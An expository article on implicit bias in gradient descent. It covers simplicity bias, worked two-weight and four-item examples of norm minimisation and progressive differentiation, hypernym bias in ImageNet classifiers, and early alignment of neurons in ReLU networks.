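# Implicit clustering and simplicity bias in gradient descent

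## Gradient descent, implicit bias, and the meanings of "simple" and "cluster"

Implicit bias is the tendency of a training procedure to reach some solutions rather than others that do equally well on the training objective. It matters for neural networks because a large network can usually fit its training data in a vast number of ways, which give different predictions on new inputs. Much of the research concerns simplicity bias, an implicit bias towards solutions that are simple in some stated sense. A smaller body of work looks for evidence that training also sorts data into groups, including groups that are not labelled.

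A neural network passes numbers through layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The most common choice of function is the ReLU, max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. A loss function L measures how badly the network's outputs miss their targets on the training examples, for instance by the average squared error. Gradient descent starts from random weights θ and repeats one step:

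θ(next) = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The gradient ∇L points in the direction of fastest increase in the loss, so each step moves the weights the opposite way, and the learning rate η sets how far. In practice most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. Theorists often prefer gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, where training becomes the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) notes that many results cover only gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. How far they carry over to real step sizes is a further question.

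### Networks that can fit noise

Classical learning theory attributes good performance on new data to limits on capacity, roughly the variety of labellings that a class of models can fit. A class that can fit only a few labellings is unlikely to fit the training set by luck, so a model that fits it should also do well on new data. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether image networks are limited in this way. They replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, with a random one and trained standard networks without changing the settings.

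The networks fitted the random labels. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.6 million weights, reached 100% training accuracy on them and 9.78% test accuracy, which is chance level. With the true labels, it also reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 85.75%. Training on random labels took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor. Networks also fitted images of random pixels. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception model reached 95.20% training accuracy with random labels.

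A network's nominal capacity can't be dismissed as misleading on the grounds that gradient descent reaches only a small, well-behaved subset of the functions the network could express. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) point out in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* that if the reachable subset were small, training on random labels in the experiment would have stalled at a high error.

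Explicit regularisation, meaning measures added to discourage complicated solutions, does not supply the missing explanation either. One such measure is weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Together, weight decay and random cropping of the images raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The effect on ImageNet was larger, with 77.84% test accuracy using all the regularisers and 59.80% using none, but even 59.80% is far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. So a network that fits its training data perfectly may do well on new data or no better than chance, and the fit alone cannot explain which. The data explain part of the difference, since random labels leave no pattern to learn. Even with true labels, though, training has to end at one of many solutions that fit equally well, and many of those do badly on new data.

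### An example with two weights

*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) gives an early general statement of the idea: where an objective has many global minima, the choice of algorithm steers training towards special ones. The smallest case fits on a page. Take a model with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and one training example, the input (2, 1) with target 2. The weights fit it whenever

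2w₁ + w₂ = 2

This is a whole line of solutions, among them (1, 0), (0, 2) and (0.8, 0.4). Let r = 2 − 2w₁ − w₂ be the shortfall and ½r² the loss. Gradient flow then gives

dw₁/dt = 2r and dw₂/dt = r

The first weight always moves twice as fast as the second, so from (0, 0) the pair travels in the direction (2, 1) until it meets the line at (0.8, 0.4). This is the point on the line nearest the origin, at a distance of about 0.89, compared with 1 for (1, 0). The weights end there even though the loss has no term for their size. In linear regression generally, gradient flow ends at the fitting solution closest to its start.

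Now write each weight as a square, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and run gradient flow on the u's instead. The model can still reach every fitting pair without a negative weight, including all three above. But the chain rule changes the motion:

dw₁/dt = 8r·w₁ and dw₂/dt = 4r·w₂

Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, with w₁ growing at twice the rate of w₂. If both u's start at 0.01, both w's start at 0.0001. By the time w₂ has grown a hundredfold, to 0.01, w₁ has grown ten-thousandfold, to 1, and the shortfall is gone. Training ends at about (0.995, 0.010), close to the sparse answer (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values on the line.

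The squares are less artificial than they look. A two-layer linear network in which every hidden unit sees a single input multiplies an incoming weight by an outgoing one, and if the two start equal in size they stay equal, as Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, show. They study a version in which each w is a difference of two squares, so that it can be negative and can start at exactly zero, with every u starting at a common value α. For the two-weight problem that version ends here:

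| Starting value α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Woodworth and colleagues prove more generally that, among all the solutions that fit the data, gradient flow converges to the one that minimises a certain penalty. As α shrinks, this penalty changes from the Euclidean length of w to the sum of its absolute values, which favours sparse solutions. This limit is hard to reach exactly because their guarantee requires an exponentially small α. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends this kind of analysis from gradient flow to gradient descent and SGD on networks with more than two layers.

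What counts as simple therefore depends on how the weights encode the function and on where they start. If only k of d inputs matter, for example, the sparse solution generalises from on the order of k log d examples, while the solution of least Euclidean length needs on the order of d. The starting weights can also affect generalisation in real networks. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 with plain SGD at a low learning rate and varied the scale of the starting weights. Training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%. A well-tuned SGD recipe removed this dependence, so the effect is specific to particular training procedures and may not be common in practice.

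A smaller norm does not always mean a lower test error. For a linear model on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that a preprocessing step raised the norm of the minimum-norm solution from about 220 to 390 and halved the test error. Also, not every loss leads to a smallest-norm fit of this kind. A classifier's loss can keep falling as its weights grow, and in that case theory often predicts the solution with the largest margin.

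### Senses of "simple"

Papers on simplicity bias use the word in at least four senses.

Some definitions of simplicity count effective units, meaning the fewest hidden neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads that the same architecture would need to compute the network's current function. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) uses this definition. For a linear network, this number is the rank of the matrix the network computes, and for a ReLU network it is the number of kinks in the network's graph.

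Other papers, such as *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), describe a solution's simplicity in terms of the statistics of the data it relies on. In this sense, a classifier that uses only low-order statistics, such as the average of each input feature and the correlations between pairs of features, is simpler than one that depends on how ten features vary together.

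Frequency is a third measure of simplicity. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes. *Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) measures a network's frequency by breaking its function into sine waves and averaging their frequencies, each weighted by its coefficient.

Finally, a function may be simple because it has a short description. The ideal measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function. No algorithm can calculate it in general, so experimenters use measures based on compression instead. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) applies Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from file compression, to functions of a few yes-or-no inputs. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) develop a theory of feature choice based on description length.

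A function can be simple in one of these senses and complex in another. The standard example is parity, the function that reports whether the number of −1s in a string of 1s and −1s is even. One line of code computes it, so by description it is about as simple as a function gets. But it has the highest possible sensitivity, as *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) notes, because flipping any single input flips the output. It is also as complex as possible by order of statistics, because on uniformly random strings no subset of the inputs except the full set carries any information about the output. *Beyond expressiveness in pairwise and higher-order models* (Rommens, Traversa and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point, in work on network models, that a very short rule can be irreducibly high-order. A sawtooth wave with a thousand teeth is also easy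 to describe, but it has a high frequency and more than a thousand kinks.

The measures do tend to agree on typical functions. Teney and colleagues found close correlations between frequency, polynomial order and compressibility across networks with random weights, though the functions also showed distinctive patterns that none of the three captured. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) reports similar correlations among other measures, with one exception. A function that copies one of its inputs has very low sensitivity but maximum entropy, because half its outputs are positive. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, for one class of networks, the smallest weight norm able to produce a string matches the string's Kolmogorov complexity up to a logarithmic factor. Correlation across random functions is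 a weaker connection than this, and it gives little assurance that the measures will agree on the features that compete in a particular dataset.

Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a more basic objection. They argue that the simplicity of a single function is never absolute, because a change of encoding can make a short description long. They know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity, under any definition, to good generalisation, whereas classical theory does have such theorems for the capacity of whole classes of functions. On their view, calling a bias a "simplicity" bias explains nothing until someone shows why that kind of simplicity suits the data.

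### Three things called clustering

"Clustering" is ambiguous too. It can refer to examples, to neurons or to classes.

Examples cluster in feature space. The features of an image are the outputs of a layer of neurons when the network processes it. Each image is a point in this space, and images with similar outputs lie close together. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (Carbonnelle, 2022) uses the term "intraclass cluster" for a group of similar examples within one labelled class. For example, roses and tulips might form separate clusters even if both are labelled only "flower".

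Neurons cluster in weight space when their weight vectors come to share a direction, which Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025) call condensation in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*. Two ReLU neurons that point the same way can merge into one without changing the output, because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. A wide network whose neurons share a few directions therefore computes a function that a narrow network could also compute, so condensation reduces the number of effective units. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) defines a group of neurons as condensing if the largest angle between any two of them shrinks to zero, and illustrates this with 200 neurons trained on four data points.

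Classes cluster into broader categories. CIFAR-100, for example, groups its 100 classes into 20 superclasses, and the flower superclass contains orchids, poppies, roses, sunflowers and tulips. A network trained on the 100 fine labels may represent the five flower classes similarly, or learn to distinguish flowers from vehicles before roses from tulips.

Depending only on the labels used in training, roses can be an intraclass cluster within "flower" or a class of their own inside that broader category. Clustering among neurons is a separate matter, because a network whose neurons share a few directions may or may not distinguish roses from tulips.

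Carbonnelle's natural clustering prior is the hypothesis that natural images fall into many clusters, that a single class is made up of several of them, and that no cluster contains examples of more than one class. The hypothesis is loose because it doesn't specify which measure of similarity defines the clusters, but it affects where a classifier should draw its boundaries. Suppose the training images of a class form two clumps with a gap between them. A learner that treats them as one cluster will assign a new image in the gap to that class, while a learner that treats them as two may not. Carbonnelle distinguishes such a prior, which describes the problem, from an inductive bias, which belongs to the learning system. Gradient descent has no explicit clustering step, so experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks use this structure.

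### Cows on grass and cows on a beach

All the test accuracies so far measure in-distribution generalisation, which is performance on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is performance on data from a different distribution. A network can be good at one and poor at the other.

In a well-known example from Beery, van Horn and Perona (2018), which Carbonnelle reproduces, an image-recognition system labelled a photograph of a cow on an alpine pasture "cow", "pasture" and "grass", each with confidence 0.99. For a cow at the seashore, its top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". It labelled another beach picture "mammal" at 0.96, but again not "cow", probably because cows on beaches were rare in the training data. In that case, grass is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the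 training data but not in other settings where someone may use the model.

If nearly every cow in a training set stands on grass, a rule about grass and a rule about the animal's shape fit the labels almost equally well, so the implicit bias largely determines which one the model learns. The two-weight model has the same problem. Its only training input has features in the proportion 2 to 1. The solutions (0.8, 0.4) and (1, 0) give the same output on any new input in that proportion, such as (4, 2), where both output 4, so no in-distribution test can distinguish them. On the input (0, 1), where the first feature is missing, (0.8, 0.4) outputs 0.4 and (1, 0) outputs 0.

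## Why broad categories are learned before fine ones

In the two-weight example, writing each weight as a square let the weight with the stronger pull grow much faster than the other. A hidden layer has much the same effect, because every path from input to output then multiplies two weights. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013) showed in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* that a linear network with a hidden layer, whose neurons apply no non-linear function, learns the strongest pattern in its data first, then the next strongest, and so on.

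In hierarchical data, the strongest patterns usually separate broad categories, so the network learns to distinguish animals from plants before one animal from another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, call this progressive differentiation. They offer it as a possible explanation for why children also generally learn broad distinctions first.

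### Four items and their properties

The four items in their example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item and has to output its properties. All four items grow, the two animals move, and the two plants have roots. Each item also has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. The inputs are one-hot, so each item has its own input neuron, which is set to 1 for that item and 0 otherwise. The inputs therefore don't indicate that a canary is more like a salmon than like an oak.

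Training depends on the input-output correlation matrix Σ, which multiplies each output by each input and sums over the examples. With one-hot inputs, Σ is just a table with a row for each property and a column for each item, containing a 1 where the item has the property and a 0 where it doesn't. The singular value decomposition splits any such matrix into a sum of components:

Σ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

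In each component, the vector v gives each item's position along some distinction, and the vector u gives each property's weight on the same distinction. The singular value s measures how strong the component is in the data.

Here the squared singular values follow from counting shared properties. Each item has three properties, shares two of them with the other member of its kingdom, and shares one with each item in the other kingdom. If v has the same sign for all four items, the counts add up to 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7, the square of the first singular value. If v is positive for animals and negative for plants, the sum is 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. If v contrasts the two members of one kingdom, the sum is 3 − 2 = 1.

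| What the component separates | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Singular value | Half strength at t = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the average item) | + | + | + | + | √7 ≈ 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals from plants | + | + | − | − | √3 ≈ 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary from salmon | + | − | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak from rose | 0 | 0 | + | − | 1 | 3.45 |

With only the first component, the network gives every item the same outputs: 1 for "grows", 0.5 for "moves" and 0.25 for "flies". The second component raises "moves" to 1 for the animals and lowers it to 0 for the plants. It also raises "flies" to 0.5 for both animals, since one of the two flies. The third component then raises "flies" to 1 for the canary and lowers it to 0 for the other animal.

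### The learning curve of a component

The times in the last column come from the exact solution. Suppose the first layer carries a component with strength c and the second layer carries it with strength d, so that the network as a whole expresses it with strength a = cd. Gradient flow on half the squared error gives

dc/dt = d(s − a) and dd/dt = c(s − a)

Each layer's rate of change contains the other layer's strength. If the two start equal they stay equal, and the equations combine into one:

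da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Its solution, for a starting strength a₀, is

a(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/a₀)

where t is the learning rate multiplied by the number of passes through the data. The curve is S-shaped. While a is small it grows like e^(2st), so for a long time almost nothing seems to happen, and then it rises quickly and levels off at s. It reaches half of its final height at

t = ln(s/a₀ − 1) / (2s)

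A larger s slightly increases the logarithm, because the component has further to grow, but it also increases the growth rate in the denominator, which has a much larger effect. The table uses a₀ = 0.001.

At t = 2.5, the component that separates animals from plants has reached 77% of its final strength, while those that separate the items within each kingdom have reached only 13%. In the hidden layer, the canary and the salmon lie close together and far from the two plants. These clusters form because the components that separate their members are still weak.

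The delay also produces temporary mistakes. The output for "a salmon can fly" should be 0 and starts near 0, but the first two components both push it up. It peaks at about 0.38 around t = 2.6 before the third brings it back down. Saxe and colleagues call these errors illusory correlations and compare them to young children's belief that worms have bones. The total error never rises during this time, because the first two components improve other outputs more than they worsen this one.

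A linear network without a hidden layer does not learn in these stages. Its components follow da/dt = s − a, so if they start at zero, they all reach half their final strength at the same time, t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The two networks can represent the same functions and finish with the same one, so in this example the bias affects only the order of learning. It affects the result if training stops early or the hidden layer is too narrow. A network with two hidden neurons ends with the two strongest components, because every other resting point is unstable. In general, keeping the k strongest components gives the smallest squared error for a matrix of rank k. The early solutions are therefore simple in that they have few effective units, and training pauses between stages near saddle points of the loss.

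### Which level of a hierarchy comes first

The result extends beyond the four items to a wide family of hierarchies. Saxe and colleagues generate artificial data from a tree whose leaves are the items. Each property starts at the root as a coin flip and passes down the branches, with a small chance of reversing at every step, so items close together in the tree share more properties. They prove that broader distinctions in such data always have larger singular values. When every branch point has many branches, the time to learn a level grows roughly as the square root of the number of categories at that level.

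Other hierarchies can be learned in a different order. People often name things most readily at a middle level, saying "bird" rather than "animal" or "robin". The *Supplementary Information* to the 2018 paper shows when a linear network would favour such a level. For a regular tree, the squared singular value of a distinction equals an item's total similarity to its own category minus its total similarity to one neighbouring category. For the canary, this is (3 + 2) − (1 + 1) = 3, as before. So a broad distinction is learned before the finer one directly below it only if the finer categories resemble each other more than they resemble items outside the broad category. If birds and fish had mostly opposite properties, so that their similarity was negative, the network could separate birds from fish before it separated animals from plants.

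### What the solution assumes

The exact solution requires linear neurons, a small learning rate and small initial weights. Both layers must also initially carry each component about equally, and the components must not interfere with one another. Small random weights approximately meet these last two conditions. If the weights start larger, the stages overlap. With a₀ = 0.1 instead of 0.001, the half-strength times in the example become 0.61, 0.81 and 1.10. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on saddle-to-saddle dynamics, observed the same shortening of the plateaus in simulations. They also showed that components with equal singular values grow together, so if all the singular values in a dataset are equal, no component is learned before another.

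The final assumption is that the inputs are whitened, meaning uncorrelated and equal in variance. One-hot items satisfy this assumption if each appears equally often, but photographs do not. An image classifier has nearly the opposite task to the four-item network. The classifier's inputs resemble each other to varying degrees, while its labels are one-hot. Since the label "terrier" is no closer to "spaniel" than to "teapot", any hierarchy must come from the images.

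The argument still holds, at least in the linear case, if the task is reversed and the network has to name an item from its seven properties. The singular values stay the same, but the inputs are now correlated, and the equation for each component becomes da/dt = 2a(s − s²a). The components then reach half strength at times 1.12, 1.84 and 3.45. The network again separates animals from plants first, although its labels don't indicate which items are animals and which are plants.

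For non-linear networks, the evidence comes from simulation. In 2013 Saxe and colleagues trained a network with tanh neurons, which flatten large values, on 32 items from a five-level tree with 1,000 properties. Its components grew at roughly the times given by the linear solution. They warned that the match probably depends on the problem. The match also depends on the training method. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), networks trained with the Muon optimiser learn all components at an equal rate, although *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that the noise from small batches restores the order.

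### Broad categories in image classifiers

*Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) tested for the same order in standard image classifiers. A hypernym is a broader term, as "dog" is to "bulldog". The 1,000 classes of ImageNet come from WordNet, a database that arranges words by such relations, so every class has a place in a hierarchy. The paper used the top level of this hierarchy to form three superclasses: 522 classes of artefacts, 398 of animals, and 80 others, including fungi and geological formations.

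They trained the networks on the 1,000 classes as usual, without superclass labels. To score superclass accuracy, they replaced each predicted class with the superclass that contains it. Calling a terrier a spaniel then counts as correct, because both belong to the same superclass.

Superclass accuracy is bound to be higher than ordinary accuracy, because some wrong answers fall into the right group by chance. As a control, the authors sorted the same 1,000 classes at random into groups of 522, 398 and 80. With groups of these sizes, about 44% of wrong answers would fall into the right group by chance. The table gives the final accuracies, in per cent, for two convolutional ResNets of different depth, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, and MobileNet-V3, a small convolutional network.

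| Scored on | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 | MobileNet-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 classes | 79 | 69.8 | 75.6 | 75.6 |
| Three WordNet superclasses | 97.7 | 96.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Three random superclasses | 87.6 | 83 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

When the trained ResNet-50 gets the class wrong, it still gets the WordNet superclass right about 89% of the time. To measure how quickly networks learn each grouping, Malashin and colleagues used relative accuracy, which is the accuracy at a given epoch (one pass through the training images) divided by the highest accuracy the network reaches on the same grouping. ResNet-50 reached 95% of its best accuracy on the WordNet superclasses after 6 epochs, and on the random superclasses after 64. In all four networks, relative accuracy rose much faster for the WordNet superclasses during the first epochs.

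Guessing already earns a substantial relative accuracy when there are only three groups. This cannot explain the gap between the WordNet groups and the random groups, since both sets have the same group sizes. The comparison was also repeated for ResNet-50 after subtracting the accuracy of guessing. The curve for random groups then matched the curve for the 1,000 classes, so the control in effect tracks how quickly the network learns fine distinctions. The WordNet curve still rose earlier.

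A test with three superclasses can show only that one very broad distinction is learned early. Progressive differentiation predicts that finer groupings take longer to learn, and this was the pattern when the animal classes were divided more and more finely. The table shows how many epochs ResNet-50 needed to reach 95% of its best accuracy on animal images.

| Number of animal superclasses | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 18 |
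|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs for WordNet groups | 6 | 12 | 13 | 20 | 25 | 48 |
| Epochs for random groups | 46 | 96 | 105 | 109 | 114 | 114 |

The network keeps learning broad categories while it learns fine ones, so the stages overlap far more than in the linear example. Superclass accuracy improved until the end of training, and after the first 10 to 20 of the 200 epochs, the remaining errors shrank at a similar relative rate for all the groupings.

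Malashin and colleagues also looked for the hierarchy in the features themselves. For every pair of classes, they estimated how often images of one had features close to those of the other, and converted these estimates into distances. They correlated these distances with the number of steps between the two classes in WordNet. The correlation rose steeply during the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the top layers midway through training, and then began to fall. One reason for caution is that their measure of class overlap gave sensible results only after they processed the features with UMAP, an algorithm that maps points into fewer dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. With raw distances, they saw no trend towards better-separated classes.

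The later fall fits with neural collapse, the late-training state in which the features of each class converge to one point and the class points spread out symmetrically. In a ResNet-152 trained for 350 epochs, some signs of collapse, including shrinking variation within each group, appeared earlier for the three superclasses than for the 1,000 classes. The symmetric arrangement never appeared for the superclasses.

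Experiments did not support two simpler explanations for why broad categories are learned first. One is that early layers, which settle sooner than late ones, are enough to recognise broad categories. But classifiers trained on intermediate layers were always worse than the top layer at recognising superclasses. The linear theory doesn't assign broad categories to early layers either, since every layer carries every distinction, more strongly towards the output. The other explanation is that broad categories depend on coarse image detail, which the network picks up first. But in tests with blurred images, networks relied on coarse detail no more early in training than they did late in training.

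The effect was weaker on CIFAR-100, where each superclass has only five classes. It also appeared in the language model BERT, fine-tuned to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. That test is weaker evidence because BERT had already learned a great deal about language, and one of the test's five superclasses, "Eukaryote", groups athletes and artists with plants.

### Meaning or shared features

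These results show that networks learn WordNet's broad categories early, but they don't show that shared meaning is the reason. Malashin and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on appearance instead. Classes under one hypernym share visual features, so the neurons that detect these features respond more often and train faster. The random groups contain as many classes as the WordNet ones but lack both a common meaning and a common appearance, so the comparison can't show which of the two explains the early learning.

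In the linear theory, the groups a network learns depend only on which features the items share. Saxe and colleagues show this by adding one property, "brightly coloured", to the four-item example. The canary and the rose have it, and the salmon and the oak don't. The split between animals and plants remains, but the third component now separates bright things from dull ones. Its singular value is about 1.36, and with a₀ = 0.001 it reaches half strength at t = 2.66. The network would learn to group the canary with the rose before it had fully separated the canary from the salmon. The salmon is now grouped with the oak, although its own properties have not changed.

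How early the network learns a category depends on both how many items it contains and how many properties they share. If a group of items shares a set of properties that no other item has, the singular value of that block is the square root of the number of items times the number of properties. Four items with ten properties in common give √40, while ten items with two in common give √20, so the network learns the smaller group first. Broad categories are usually learned first because they contain more items, but a narrow category can be learned earlier if its members have enough in common. In noisy data, there is also a threshold below which the network does not learn the category at all.

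Differences in class frequency can lead a model to learn some distinctions before others, even when the classes have no hierarchy of meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, trained a model on four classes with one-hot labels, two of them common and two rare. At first the model assigned everything to one common class. By step 13 it had begun to separate the two common classes, and by step 30 it was starting to recognise the rare ones. It didn't stop confusing the rare classes with each other until around step 55.

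The same authors connect the linear theory to language models, which learn by predicting the next word. The relevant matrix records which words can follow which contexts, and words that can follow the same contexts have similar rows. They trained a small transformer on sentences such as "The organism that grows roots is …". It separated animals from plants by epoch 20 and learned finer traits, such as living in water, between epochs 40 and 200. They proved that learning follows this order for a simplified model trained with squared error, not the loss that language models use. In *Humans and transformer LMs*, Jian and Manning (2026) likewise observed that GPT-2 small showed behaviour typical of a whole class of words before behaviour specific to single words.

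Grammar and meaning affect the statistics of text, and the taxonomy of animals is reflected in the features they share in photographs, so a learning order based on shared features will often look like one based on meaning. The two orders differ where the taxonomy doesn't match the features. Malashin and colleagues found blocks of related classes in ResNet-50's early confusions between ImageNet classes, but the blocks had gaps and only partly matched the WordNet tree.

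## How a wide network starts out behaving like a narrow one

A linear network with small initial weights learns the strongest pattern in its data first, and until it picks up the next one, a single hidden neuron could represent what it has learned. ReLU networks go through a similar phase. While their weights are still small, the neurons' weight vectors turn towards a few shared directions, and the network then behaves as if it had one neuron per direction. This turning is called early alignment, and it is the form condensation takes at the start of training.

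Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly first described this behaviour in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features* (2018). They trained a network with 200 hidden neurons to pass through five points, with heights 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1. A network of that size can produce almost any curve between the points. With small initial weights, the result was usually a straight line from each point to the next, whereas larger initial weights gave an irregular curve. The kinks in the network's graph first moved and lined up with one another while the loss hardly changed, and then the loss fell.

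### Neurons that train independently

In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron has a vector of incoming weights v and an outgoing weight u, and it adds u·ReLU(v·x) to the output. During training, neurons affect one another only through the network's error on each example. When all the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero for every input, so the errors depend on the labels alone and each neuron trains almost as if the others were absent.

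For a classifier with labels y = ±1 and the usual logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y·output)), gradient flow for a single neuron is then approximately

du/dt = G(v) and dv/dt = u ∇G(v)

where G(v) is the average of ½·y·ReLU(v·x) over the training examples. G is large when a neuron with incoming weights v responds strongly to positive examples and weakly to negative ones. It depends on the data and not on the number of neurons.

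Let r be the length of v, and suppose that u starts with the same absolute value. Gradient flow keeps the two equal and never changes the sign of u. Since doubling v doubles G(v), the neuron's size and direction follow separate rules:

- The direction v/r moves uphill on G if u is positive and downhill if u is negative, at a speed that does not depend on r.
- The size r grows exponentially, at the rate G(v/r) if u is positive and −G(v/r) if u is negative.

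A small neuron turns as fast as a large one, so its direction can settle long before it is large enough to affect the output.

### Four directions for XOR

XOR, or "exclusive or", is a standard example of a problem that no linear classifier can solve. Let e₁ = (1, 0) and e₂ = (0, 1). The points e₁ and −e₁ have the label +1, and the points e₂ and −e₂ have the label −1. A neuron with incoming weights (v₁, v₂) responds to the two positive points with ReLU(v₁) and ReLU(−v₁), which add up to |v₁|. Its responses to the negative points add up to |v₂|. Averaging over four points and multiplying by ½ gives

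G(v) = (|v₁| − |v₂|) / 8

Among vectors of length 1, G has its maximum of 1/8 at e₁ and −e₁ and its minimum of −1/8 at e₂ and −e₂. Neurons with positive u turn towards e₁ or −e₁, whichever is nearer, and those with negative u turn towards e₂ or −e₂. The neurons gather in these four directions, however many there are.

If a neuron starts with v = (0.003, 0.004) and u = 0.005, then at first v₁ grows and v₂ shrinks, both at the rate u/8. By time 5.8 the incoming weights are (0.007, 0), and from then on they grow like e^(t/8), taking another 40 units of time to reach length 1. If all the initial weights were a hundred times smaller, the incoming weights would still take 5.8 units to change direction, but the growth would take 77. Smaller initial weights therefore separate the two phases more clearly.

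The four directions in this example are equally good, so all the neurons end up growing at the same rate. If the point at −e₁ moved halfway towards the origin, G's peak in that direction would drop to 1/16. By the time the neurons along e₁ had grown a hundredfold, those along −e₁ would have grown only tenfold.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*. The smaller the initial weights, the larger the factor by which neurons aligned with the directions where |G| is greatest outgrow the others. The network then behaves like one with a single neuron for each of those directions until the weights are no longer small. The proof assumes a slightly smoothed ReLU and inputs with an odd number of dimensions. For the later part of this phase, it also excludes data points perpendicular to any direction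 where |G| is greatest, so their XOR data consist of clusters around the four points.

They checked the prediction with ordinary ReLUs and two-dimensional inputs, which do not meet the conditions of the proof. After 8,192 epochs, almost all of the 4,096 neurons pointed in the four predicted directions, and the few exceptions had smaller weights. When they changed the angle between the two classes from 90° to 60°, the neurons again gathered in four directions, at −30°, 90°, 150° and −90°, the extremes of G for the new data.

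The clusters in the data affect which directions the neurons gather around, but none of these directions points at a cluster. If one class lies along the line at 0° and the other along the line at 60°, each favoured direction is at right angles to one class and 30° away from the nearest cluster of the other. A neuron that points this way does not respond to the other class, but it responds less strongly to its own class than it would if it pointed directly at a cluster.

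### Competition for growth

The initial direction of a neuron also affects how large it becomes. In the XOR example, compare two neurons with positive u and equal size, one starting along e₁ and the other almost along e₂. The first grows from the start, while the second takes about 10 units of time to turn and is by then 3.5 times smaller than the first. Both then grow at the same rate, so the ratio between their sizes stays the same while the weights remain small. The first neuron contributes about 12 times as much to the output because both its incoming and outgoing weights are larger.

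*It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) finds that a neuron's growth depends exponentially on the angle between its weights and its target direction. Competition then adds to the advantage of well-aligned neurons, because once they start to reduce the loss, the errors shrink, and so do the gradients that would have made other neurons grow. In a two-class task based on CIFAR-10, the initial angle largely predicted how large each neuron would become. This result offers an explanation for "lottery tickets", which are small parts of a network that can learn the task about as well as the whole if trained alone from their original weights.

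Pinson also trained a network on XOR-like data whose four clusters lay at different distances from the origin. The neurons aligned in four groups, each at a different speed, and the loss fell in four steps.

### Why width still matters

Four neurons, one in each of the four directions, can represent XOR, but training needs more neurons to find that solution reliably. In the four-point example, a randomly initialised neuron is equally likely to end up in any of the four directions, so four neurons cover all of them only 9% of the time, while 20 neurons do so 99% of the time.

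A network can need many more neurons to learn a function than to compute it. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) shows this for the parity of k inputs hidden among D. Once the relevant inputs are known, a network needs only on the order of k neurons to compute the parity. To find those inputs from gradients with errors of up to τ, it must start with at least on the order of D^(k−2)·τ² independent neuron responses. For k = 4, doubling D quadruples this bound. The result applies to an idealised model of training with noisy gradients, not to gradient descent itself, but it suggests that a wide variety of neurons at the start can be useful even if training later reduces them to a few effective units.

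Early alignment can also remove directions that the network needs. *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2025) constructs a simple dataset that a network with small initial weights never fits, even with infinitely many neurons and unlimited training time. The best solution needs some neurons to point in directions that all of them have left. The paper's rigorous account of early alignment covers classification and regression with ordinary ReLU networks of any width. It holds for initial weights below a definite size, not only in the limit of zero.

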